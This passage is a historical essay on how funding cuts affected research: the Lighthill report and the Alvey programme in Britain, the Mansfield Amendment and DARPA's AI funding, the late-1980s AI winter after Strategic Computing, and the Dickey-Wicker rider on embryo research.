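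James Fleck, another historian of the episode, interprets it as established disciplines defending themselves against a newcomer. Unlike Agar's, his reading explains why Lighthill approved of nervous-system research, since Lighthill regarded it as part of the life sciences. Lighthill assigned each acceptable part of AI to an older subject, leaving almost nothing for a separate field of AI. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, he said he had aimed to discourage cooperation between biologists and computer scientists so that each group could develop in its own way. The scientific establishment was not united, though. Sir Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company and a member of the council, disagreed with the report.

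These readings are compatible, and Haigh's matters most for measuring the effect of the cut. If the council had already decided to stop paying for Michie's laboratory, it would probably have found another way to do it. The report itself spread the damage. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade, and Howe thinks it reached the United States to a lesser extent. The ALPAC report had a similar effect on its field's reputation, and in the British case this effect probably did more harm than the loss of any single grant.

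### The Alvey programme

Government funding returned because Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of intelligent computer in the early 1980s, and British officials feared falling behind. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) records that the research council's computing subcommittee proposed long-term work on "intelligent knowledge based systems" in May 1982. A committee under John Alvey proposed a larger version in September. Hansard's *Computer technology committee* lists executives from the electronics companies GEC and Plessey among the committee's members, along with Needham, who had commented on Lighthill's report nine years earlier.

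The government launched the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983. It covered advanced information technology in general, so AI received only part of the money. The field regained its funding partly by changing its name. According to Michie, officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and chose "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid association with the research that Lighthill had discredited.

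Britain could fund AI through the Alvey programme without repudiating Lighthill. A 1982 review called his report right for its day, and Lighthill himself praised the programme. Both judgements make sense if expert systems had given AI the practical uses it lacked in 1972. But British research that had survived on a small budget had helped persuade Japan to invest in the plans that prompted Alvey. Howe writes that Edinburgh's Prolog strongly influenced those plans.

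British AI recovered quickly once the Alvey money arrived. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, and a new master's degree soon produced 40 to 50 graduates a year. Alvey also paid for a large five-year project on continuous speech recognition at Edinburgh. In his evaluation of the programme, summarised in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, Erik Arnold called it a big success in reviving British AI. But he found that when the Japanese plans became known, Britain had very few scientists in the field and probably only one university department able to do the work.

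Michie was less impressed, because he thought the programme had kept Lighthill's division between engineering and the study of the mind and left little room for machine learning, in which programs improve from data or experience. Individuals and companies kept some of that work going without government help. Michie thought the omission was damaging partly because human experts often can't explain how they work, so an engineer who builds an expert system by interviewing them will miss much of their skill. A program that learns from examples of their decisions can avoid this problem. Michie had a stake in the argument, but machine learning did go on to dominate AI.

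### How long was the delay?

The ten years between FREDDY losing its funding in 1973 and the start of Alvey in 1983 overstate the delay for some subjects. Automated reasoning at Edinburgh shows no obvious delay, and Prolog flourished. Robotics lost more. Members of the FREDDY team went on to develop RAPT, a language for telling robots how to assemble objects, which they described in print in 1978. But the department worked mostly on other subjects, and robotics became one of its main activities again only under Alvey. A delay of five to ten years seems reasonable for robotics and similar bridge research in Britain.

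That range is little more than a guess based on a few dates. The true delay could be much shorter, because Edinburgh's founders were already at odds and might have broken up the group even without Lighthill's report. It could also be longer, because the funding in 1983 did not bring back people who had settled abroad. For AI worldwide, the delay was probably small, because the largest laboratories were American. Michie himself conceded that cutting the field's funding in Britain may not have harmed it in America or Japan, though he pointed out that Britain accounted for a substantial share of the world's best work in 1973.

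## The Mansfield Amendment and American defence research

The large American AI laboratories depended on the military as heavily as Edinburgh had depended on the Science Research Council. According to a report repeated in Communications of the ACM, DARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than everyone else combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. In November 1969 Congress put a condition on the Defense Department's research money that became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Histories of AI often count it among the causes of a slump in the 1970s. Mansfield was concerned with university science in general, of which AI was a very small part.

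The Mansfield Amendment was Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised military spending for the 1970 fiscal year. It barred the Pentagon from using that money for research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military task.

Mansfield thought the Pentagon was the wrong agency to pay for university science. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, he quoted NSF figures showing that, under the 1970 budget request, the Pentagon would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research that universities traditionally do, and NSF $277 million. He suggested reducing the Pentagon's academic funding to 25% of NSF's by the end of the 1971 fiscal year. If NSF's spending stayed the same, the Pentagon would pay about $69 million, a cut of more than three quarters. If NSF took over everything the Pentagon dropped, the Pentagon would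 still pay about $118 million. Mansfield was willing to accept either outcome, and said that a lower total "would not be a national calamity".

John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, denied that his department supported more academic basic research than NSF did. He said Mansfield's figure included a good deal of applied work, much of it classified. The disagreement was partly about what "basic research" meant. One of Foster's deputies, Donald MacArthur, told Physics Today that if it meant knowledge for its own sake, the Pentagon did none.

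### How long the strict wording applied

Section 203 covered only funds authorised "by this Act", which meant money for the fiscal year ending on 30 June 1970. More than four months of that year had passed before the law took effect. In May 1970 the House of Representatives voted to drop the restriction for the following year, but Mansfield and others hoped to restore it.

Congress settled on a weaker version in Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which became law on 7 October. The section required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the Secretary of Defense. It applied to money authorised by "this or any other Act", so it was not limited to a single year's funds. Almost any research in computing or physics has a potential military use, so an administration that wanted to fund a project could easily have met the new standard.

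Some histories still place the change in 1973. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, writes that Congress passed legislation that year forbidding DARPA to fund work not directly related to military needs, citing a history of AI by Nils Nilsson, a researcher at SRI. Congress may have returned to the subject in 1973, but the direct-relationship test dates from 1969, and Congress had relaxed it by the end of 1970. The later date probably reflects when AI researchers felt the change. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, and the Lighthill report was published in 1973. Dating the amendment to 1973 makes it and these later events look like a single setback for the field.

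### What the Pentagon disqualified

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how the Pentagon had applied Section 203. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, completed that June, describes a review of about 6,600 basic research projects. The military services disqualified 434 of them, or 6.5%.

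| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| DARPA | 403 | 0 | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | none |

Only 220 of the disqualified projects had any money from the 1970 fiscal year. They accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research. Of the $8.8 million, $6.6 million belonged to projects that already had their funding or to work in the military's own laboratories, so the services cancelled just $2.2 million in planned spending, or 0.6% of the money available for basic research. They let most of the other projects run to the end of their contracts.

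GAO warned that one year's funding understated the loss, because the services usually paid for projects in yearly instalments. The 72 Air Force projects that were due $3.9 million in 1970 had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more. But even if the full $8.8 million had recurred every year, the direct cut would have been only about 2% of the Pentagon's basic research spending.

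The cuts hit a few subjects much harder than others. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million, and closed the programme. The Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics. The Army gave up some pure mathematics, including work on Riemann surfaces that it had supported for 16 years even though its own laboratories saw no direct use for it.

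Other projects were easier to give up. The Navy stopped funding research on preventing tooth decay through diet after 14 years because it decided that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped a study of whistling swans, which it had funded to reduce collisions with aircraft. It also dropped work on a rabies vaccine because the NIH was responsible for that subject. The NIH was already supporting the same investigator, so rabies research already had another funder.

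The Pentagon gave its reviewers no common standard, and officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant. Decisions therefore depended heavily on the reviewer. In the Navy, the scientists closest to the work rejected 5 of 200 general physics projects, but 47 had failed by the end of the review. An Air Force team without astronomers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official reinstated 73 of them.

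### Cuts beyond the letter of the law

Officials also used the test where the law did not require it. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reports that the Pentagon applied it to money left over from earlier years, and this broader reading helped end a substantial number of projects. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, said his department was trying to follow Congress's intent and not just its wording.

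But Hansen also said that the cuts came from budget problems. The projects that Section 203 put in doubt were worth far less than the amount the Air Force had to save, so it used the test mainly to decide which programmes to cut. The Pentagon was reducing its basic and applied research budget by 13–15% that year in any case. Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, put the fall in its university research funding at roughly $20 million. In Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects*, he estimates that projects affected by the amendment made up perhaps $5 million of that fall.

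The indirect effect was therefore probably larger than the $2.2 million that the services formally cancelled, although nobody produced a total. It is unclear how much of this was a loss to science as a whole, because without the amendment the Air Force would have had to save the same amount elsewhere. The amendment moved the cuts towards nuclear physics, astronomy and pure mathematics, and away from work with an obvious military use.

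The amendment also changed how researchers had to describe their work. From December 1969, project managers had to explain in writing, as simply as possible, how each project served the military. University scientists, who had for years called their research "pure", worried that they would have to defend the same explanation to antiwar students. The National Research Council says the amendment quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research and often pushed that support towards applications. On GAO's figures, the shift towards applications was probably the more important effect, since a project could survive by becoming more applied.

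### Competing for civilian money

Mansfield had expected Congress to decide whether NSF should take over the work the Pentagon dropped. Congress said in the October 1970 law that NSF should provide a larger share of support for basic research, but this was a statement of opinion and came with no money.

NSF asked for $10 million for the 1971 fiscal year to cope with the extra applications. That was more than the $8.8 million in the disqualified projects, but it was only a request, and the year before, Congress had given NSF $438 million when the President had asked for about $500 million. The $10 million was also meant for researchers whom NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission had dropped. William McElroy, NSF's director, said that projects hit by the amendment would "have to come in and compete with all the other proposals".

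The National Science Foundation was supposed to replace the Pentagon's physics funding, but its own physics awards fell from 283 in the 1969 fiscal year to 245 in 1970, and their value fell from $30.4 million to $28.2 million. NSF's *Annual Report 1970* (1971) records a sharp rise in requests for money in mathematics, physics, astronomy and chemistry, which it attributes largely to changed priorities at other agencies. The money available hardly grew, so NSF turned down more proposals.

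Some work did move successfully. In the 1970 fiscal year NSF became the main funder of the Arecibo Observatory, a radio telescope in Puerto Rico that the Pentagon had built and supported. According to the National Research Council, several of the Pentagon's basic research programmes in computer science also moved to NSF because of the amendment. These transfers show that r, the share of lost money that others replaced, was above zero, but the sources don't give enough information to estimate it. A large observatory was also much easier to transfer than a mathematician's small grant.

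### How DARPA defended its AI research

DARPA reviewed 403 research projects under Section 203 and found all of them relevant. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already gone through all the agency's projects in late 1967 and early 1968, looking for work that would make a large military difference. If so, DARPA began turning towards military purposes more than a year before the amendment.

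GAO was not convinced that every project passed. It questioned a project worth nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioural scientists at two universities, which seemed to the auditors better suited to NSF. DARPA's written defence listed many possible uses for the tools, including helping the military find suitable harbours, keep track of spare parts, and work out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down many aircraft while others shot down none.

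AI survived in much the same way. Nilsson (2009), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, quotes Lawrence Roberts, then head of DARPA's computing office. Roberts said the amendment brought a lot of paperwork and forced him to include more development work alongside the research, but he didn't think he had to drop any projects because of it. "We could always find a way to defend computer science," he wrote. Cordell Green, who defended the AI budget under Roberts, did not find this very difficult either. He argued that the Defense Department was a huge information-processing organisation, so all sorts of computer science were relevant to it. Both men were describing their own success, but GAO's count of zero disqualified projects supports their accounts.

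The terms of the funding changed more than the amount. In the 1960s DARPA had backed groups it trusted, without holding formal competitions or requiring them to promise particular results. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, later called the military a "wildly indulgent master".

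Roberts had begun to tighten this arrangement in 1969 by giving AI a formal programme and its own budget line, which made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to examine. DARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers had to write milestones into their proposals, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". J.C.R. Licklider, who had started the generous funding in the 1960s, returned to run the computing office in the 1970s but could not get approval for a new research programme of his own.

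### The American Study Group and George Heilmeier

After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI research. The panel, known as the American Study Group, included some of the field's leading figures but raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. The National Research Council, drawing on the historian James Fleck, says the two reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics and towards research with a defined military mission. This especially hurt SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robots. But Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, maintained that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

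The dates partly support Amarel. Shakey, SRI's best-known robot, moved on wheels and could plan a route and push objects around a room. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, dates the research from 1966 to 1972, so it had ended before Lighthill's report was published and before the American panel met. The reviews may still have led to SRI losing money for later robots. But the National Research Council gives no figure for the loss, and it also says that DARPA's expectations of SRI had changed, which could have caused trouble even without Lighthill's report.

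The panel's work also informed George Heilmeier, an electronics engineer and Pentagon research official who became DARPA's director in late 1974. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he recalled finding that the agency was spending a good deal on AI research that was not yet contributing to national security. Some researchers sent no useful reports and expected money without writing proposals. One university visitor told him his job was just to get the money to them.

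Heilmeier read every funding order before signing it and asked a standard list of questions about each project. He wanted to know what the researchers were trying to do, what was new in their approach, and what difference it would make to national security if it worked. He also asked about the cost, the time it would take, and what he called the "midterm and final exams".

Heilmeier asked some AI researchers to work on two military problems, identifying Morse code operators by how they tapped the key and picking out submarines from underwater sound recordings. In return, DARPA would continue to fund their basic research. He judged both efforts reasonably successful, and they gave him something to show Congress. This is one side's account, given thirty years later, and researchers who had enjoyed the earlier freedom would probably tell it differently. It fits the National Research Council's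 view that DARPA changed its demands on researchers more than its level of funding.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

The American evidence on both money and interest is mostly against the view, common in online histories, that 1974 to 1980 was the first AI winter. The case for a winter includes the British cuts, the end of DARPA's speech programme, the loss of robotics money at SRI and the stricter terms everywhere else.

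The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much". These were the main American centres, so a general collapse in funding should have shown up there. But the Council gives no yearly amounts for the period, and it relied more on published histories and interviews than on DARPA's own records. American consumer prices also rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a laboratory whose grants stayed level in dollars could afford considerably less by 1978.

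Haigh measured interest in AI by the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The general expansion of computing does not explain this growth, because the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. In 1977, nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference.

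The growth in membership is good evidence that people were not abandoning AI, since students and researchers were unlikely to join the field's society in growing numbers if they thought the field was finished. But the figures don't show how many members worked on AI full time, had a grant, or did research at all. SIGART's bulletin described part of the field as a diffuse set of people in other subjects who thought AI might be relevant to them. A researcher who lost a robotics grant could also remain a member, so membership could rise while funding fell.

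Haigh suggests that any slowdown at DARPA was worst at the few famous laboratories, whose members went on to write the memoirs and give the keynote speeches. That would explain why researchers remember a winter that doesn't appear in the field's membership records. But it is harder to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding that three of those laboratories kept most of their money. Most likely, they mainly lost freedom. They had to write more proposals, report more often and do more applied work, and people who remembered the 1960s could reasonably have experienced that as a decline.

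"Winter" is therefore a poor name for what happened to American AI as a whole in the 1970s, though it suits robotics at SRI better. It is harder to judge whether the stricter terms slowed the science. Laboratories that spent more time on military applications had less time for open-ended questions, and the ideas they didn't pursue would not appear in grant totals or membership lists. The Morse code and submarine projects may also have taught researchers something they would not have learned under an unrestricted grant.

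## The end of Strategic Computing and the AI winter of the late 1980s

Historians dispute the AI winter of the 1970s, but the one that began in the late 1980s had clear effects on grants, student places and conference attendance. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls it the real AI winter. It began during Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years.

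Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA get the money for Strategic Computing. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how the Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum praised the project at its launch in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments warning of the threat it posed. DARPA promised Congress three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic adviser for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. About 60% of the money went to industry. According to the National Research Council, more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

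The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished, and they never gained complete access to its records. They describe a pyramid-shaped plan in which better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would make AI possible, and AI would run the demonstrations. But DARPA started work on every level at once, so the contractors building the demonstrations had to use whatever technology already existed.

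### Federal spending up to 1988 and after

If the government had turned against AI in 1987, its spending should have fallen the following year. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, show the total still rising:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Federal AI research, without it | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
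| DARPA's basic research in AI | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Civilian agencies' basic research in AI | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

The larger total overstates spending on AI research, because it seems to include Strategic Computing's spending on chips and computers. The two totals for 1986 differ by $116 million, which is Roland and Shiman's figure for the programme's entire allocation that year. Excluding the programme, the total fell by $6 million in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by $8 million, but civilian agencies spent $8.5 million more, so federal spending on basic AI research barely changed. The civilian agencies may not have intended to replace DARPA's money.

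This series stops in 1988, and the best evidence for the next few years is DARPA's budget. Roland and Shiman report that the agency's computing office had $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third. The $16 million cut equaled 6% of all federal AI spending in 1987, or 10% if Strategic Computing is excluded, so the direct loss was fairly small even if nobody replaced the money.

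DARPA restored much of the basic AI money for 1991, but the recovery may not have lasted. The budget that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. By then DARPA had spread its AI funding across several applied programmes, one of which received about $60 million in 1995 for AI and other software. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether its total spending on AI rose or fell in the 1990s.

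### What DARPA gave up

Strategic Computing's first funding cuts came from wider spending reductions unrelated to AI. Late in 1985 Congress cut funding for defence research, and President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the budget. Between January and July 1986, the combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Within the programme, funding for work on new computers fell most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. Funding for AI work fell by less than $2 million and rose above its earlier level the next year. The programme's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988.

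By then DARPA was already abandoning the driverless vehicle. Martin Marietta, a defence contractor, had built it near Denver, where shadows, patches in the asphalt and low autumn sun confused its vision system. The vehicle improved a good deal in 1987. That summer it crossed open country on a route its software had chosen, and in November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour in a road test and steered around plastic rubbish bins.

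The day after the November test, officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the performance targets and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, but few wanted it. The Army wasn't interested either. One officer objected that the vehicle would make an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

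After DARPA stopped paying for an expensive demonstration of a driverless vehicle, research continued at Carnegie Mellon, which had built a cheaper one, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. DARPA increased Navlab's budget, and from 1991 it also started new programmes for unmanned military vehicles.

The cuts aimed at AI itself came mainly from Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but he compared the current attempts to rowing to the moon. He thought DARPA had too little money to force its way past the obstacles and should instead wait, like a surfer, for a promising wave. He ended contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies developing general-purpose software for expert systems, and cut funding for expert-system research from $5.2 million in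 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But he raised the budget for speech recognition and started new programmes in machine learning and neural modelling.

Schwartz favoured parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at the same time. Stephen Squires, who ran this work at DARPA, wanted to build a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. He increasingly intended it for scientific and engineering problems, such as aircraft design. His plans helped shape a federal programme in high-performance computing, for which the White House requested $638 million across all agencies for the 1992 fiscal year. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and the programme disappeared from its budget in 1993.

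Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that the programme's AI goals had disappeared entirely by 1990. That is fair for the goal of general machine intelligence but too sweeping for AI research. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz in November 1989, was sceptical of AI at first, but leading researchers visited him and convinced him that the field needed DARPA's money to survive, and he restored funding that Schwartz had cut. In 1990 the military used DART, one of the programme's planning systems, to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

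### Why customers stopped buying

Most of the private money in AI had gone into expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. A simplified rule for preparing a computer order might be "if the customer wants another disk drive and the cabinet is full, add a second cabinet."

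The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used the best-known expert system, XCON. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Such claims attracted many imitators. One founder of an expert-system company recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week.

Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. DARPA, an important customer, had spent over $8 million on Lisp machines for its researchers by the end of 1985, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. But general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and other companies improved quickly, and customers soon had little reason to pay for special hardware.

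Companies that sold expert-system software struggled even though cheaper workstations meant their customers no longer needed Lisp machines. Customers had bought the software to save on experts, but had to hire new ones to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially after the boom had pushed up the wages of AI specialists. The systems were also brittle, since a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete.

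Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because their products became standard in ordinary businesses. Their success in roughly the same period makes it unlikely that expert systems failed simply because investors had no money for new software.

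DARPA ran into similar limits. It wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules, when existing ones had about 2,000. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes the book's figure of 20 person-years to produce the 475 rules of MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. Faster computers could run the rules more quickly, but people still had to write them. DARPA had hoped that IntelliCorp and Teknowledge would supply tools to speed this up, but they did not succeed.

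### Which decline came first

Some researchers saw the danger of a collapse well before DARPA made any cuts. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, start-ups failed, large companies lost interest and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought it unlikely, but much of it later happened.

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, while federal AI spending rose until at least 1988. DARPA made its large cuts to AI between 1988 and 1990, so public interest had begun to fall before the main government cuts. DARPA's 1986 budget cuts mostly spared AI and are unlikely to have frightened investors. Commercial problems are also enough to explain the private-sector collapse, since Sun's workstations would have undercut Lisp machines whatever DARPA did.

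The public and private declines were connected. The National Research Council writes that Strategic Computing drew a great deal of industry investment and venture capital into AI, and that the market for Lisp machines was clearly tied to the programme. Government money had probably made the boom bigger, so investors had more to lose when it ended. *ARPA and SCI* concludes that the end of the programme partly caused the winter. The order of events suggests that the programme's end deepened a decline already under way.

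### What shrank and what kept growing

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that conference attendance fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999. This probably exaggerates the loss of researchers, because by 1984 the main conference had started to feel like a trade show, and people who came to sell software or recruit staff had little reason to return once the market collapsed. But grants for AI also became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

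Teaching held up much better. In 1991 the two main American computing societies recommended that every computer science student study ten subject areas, one of which was AI and robotics. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Professors with permanent posts could keep teaching without grants, but prospective doctoral students without funding might never enter the field.

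Companies also continued to use AI under other names. In the 1990s they often called rule-based programs "business logic". The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules for patenting algorithms account for some of the increase.

The slump was also less international than most histories suggest. In South Korea, AI funding and publications both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Japan had planned to spend about $500 million over a decade on its Fifth Generation project. *ARPA and SCI* quotes Roland and Shiman as concluding that the project strengthened Japanese computing but did not put it ahead of the United States. Japan's result makes it doubtful that steadier American funding would have saved the expert-system approach.

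### Neural networks outside AI

Today's AI methods come mostly from neural networks, which mainstream AI researchers had abandoned long before the winter. A neural network passes information through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the network gives better answers. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one in the late 1950s with American military money. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights could recognise only a very limited range of patterns. By the 1980s the leading AI textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a sentence or two.

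More layers removed the limitation but made training harder, because researchers had to work out how much each weight had contributed to a wrong answer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution called backpropagation. It changes each weight w according to the rule

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where E is the size of the network's error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The program calculates it for every weight by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Nobody has to interview an expert or write a rule, but training takes a great many examples and a lot of computing power.

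Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and many other neural network researchers were in engineering or physics. They often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, so the poor reputation of "artificial intelligence" probably did them less harm. In the mid-1980s, a group at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, began training networks to read handwritten digits. The US Postal Service, which wanted to read postal codes automatically, supplied the examples. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines.

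Canada became the main centre of neural network research after Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto. He moved partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in Reagan's missile defence programme. The abundance of military money in American computer science therefore helped Canada gain its leading researcher in the field. Other groups later worked in Montreal, New York and Lugano, Switzerland.

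Statistical methods also spread inside AI. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California published a book on Bayesian networks, which link possible causes and effects by probabilities and update them as new evidence arrives. Within a few years, leading AI researchers had adopted probabilistic methods, around the time language researchers took up IBM's statistical approach. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in older methods made room for new ideas like these.

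### The effect on the work that later succeeded

The cut in Strategic Computing's AI work probably delayed neural networks very little. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme had discounted the technology, so DARPA had little neural network funding to withdraw. Schwartz started funding neural modelling while cutting expert systems, and Carnegie Mellon later used neural networks in a successor to the original Navlab.

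Slow computers were a more serious obstacle than funding. *ARPA and SCI* gives Hinton's explanation that neural networks did not work well earlier because computers were thousands of times too slow and training datasets were thousands of times too small. No plausible AI budget would have closed gaps of that size in the 1990s. DARPA's move into parallel computing may even have helped a little, since neural networks benefit from many processors working at once, although modern machines are quite different from the ones DARPA funded.

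Hinton also blamed mistakes in how researchers set up their networks, such as poor starting values for the weights. With more students and grants, someone might have found these mistakes sooner. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, so the general shortage of AI grants could have delayed the field by some years. But AI's main centres had also shown little interest in neural networks during the boom, when most of the money and students went to expert systems and similar methods, so the boom may have held this research back more than the winter did.

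## The Dickey-Wicker rider and human embryo research

Most of the cuts in computing came from disappointment and tight budgets, but Congress withheld federal money from human embryo research for a moral reason, at a time when many scientists thought the subject promising. Since 1996 it has attached the Dickey-Wicker rider to the yearly spending law for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH. The rider bars the department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos.

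The Dickey-Wicker rider prevented a federal programme from starting, since there was hardly any funding to withdraw. Officials had kept NIH out of embryo research since the 1970s, and Congress opened the way for it only in 1993. In September 1994 a panel of NIH advisers recommended that the agency fund research on embryos left over from fertility treatment and on some embryos created for research. Republicans won both houses of Congress that November. In December President Clinton rejected funding for research on the created embryos, and the Republican Congress later used the rider to block funding for research on the leftover ones too.

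The rider passed with little debate. Kearl recounts in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* that a House committee added it to an emergency spending bill, and the full House never voted on it separately. The government had just been through two shutdowns, and the Senate approved the whole bill 82–8. Clinton signed it on 26 January 1996.

### Cell lines and the embryos they come from

The rider forbids the department to fund "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes". It also forbids funding for research in which embryos are destroyed, discarded, or knowingly exposed to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. Congress widened the definition of an embryo in 1997 to include one made from an ordinary body cell, presumably because scientists had just announced Dolly, the cloned sheep.

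Anyone else may pay for the same work where state law allows it, as it does in most states. Louisiana, however, bans destroying embryos for any purpose. Congress can use the same kind of rider against any research it dislikes. A spending bill for the same department, which Congress printed in June 2026, would bar funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

The rider became much more important in 1998, when James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells. An embryo about five days old is a hollow ball with a small clump of cells inside. Researchers remove the clump, which destroys the embryo, and grow the cells in a dish. Under the right conditions the cells divide indefinitely, producing a population called a cell line. They are pluripotent, meaning they can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Researchers hoped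 to use them to study early development and to replace tissue lost to diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's.

Making a new line therefore fell under the rider. Thomson had used money from Geron, a California biotechnology company. But one line can supply laboratories around the world for decades, and those laboratories never handle an embryo. The rider's wording left it unclear whether the government could fund their work.

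### From the 1999 opinion to Sherley v. Sebelius

In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised NIH that it could fund research on embryonic stem cells. She reasoned that the cells were not embryos under the rider's definition, so research on them was not research in which embryos were destroyed. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the President, disliked this separation between making and using the cells. It thought scientists who relied on federal money would lose something if they could not take part in making them, and recommended that Congress allow funding for both. NIH issued rules based on Rabb's opinion in August 2000 and invited applications, but made no grants before Clinton left office.

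President Bush put the applications on hold. On 9 August 2001 he announced a compromise: the government would fund research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not on any made after that day. Officials estimated that about 60 lines qualified, but only a little over 20 proved to be available. Congress passed bills to widen the policy in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both.

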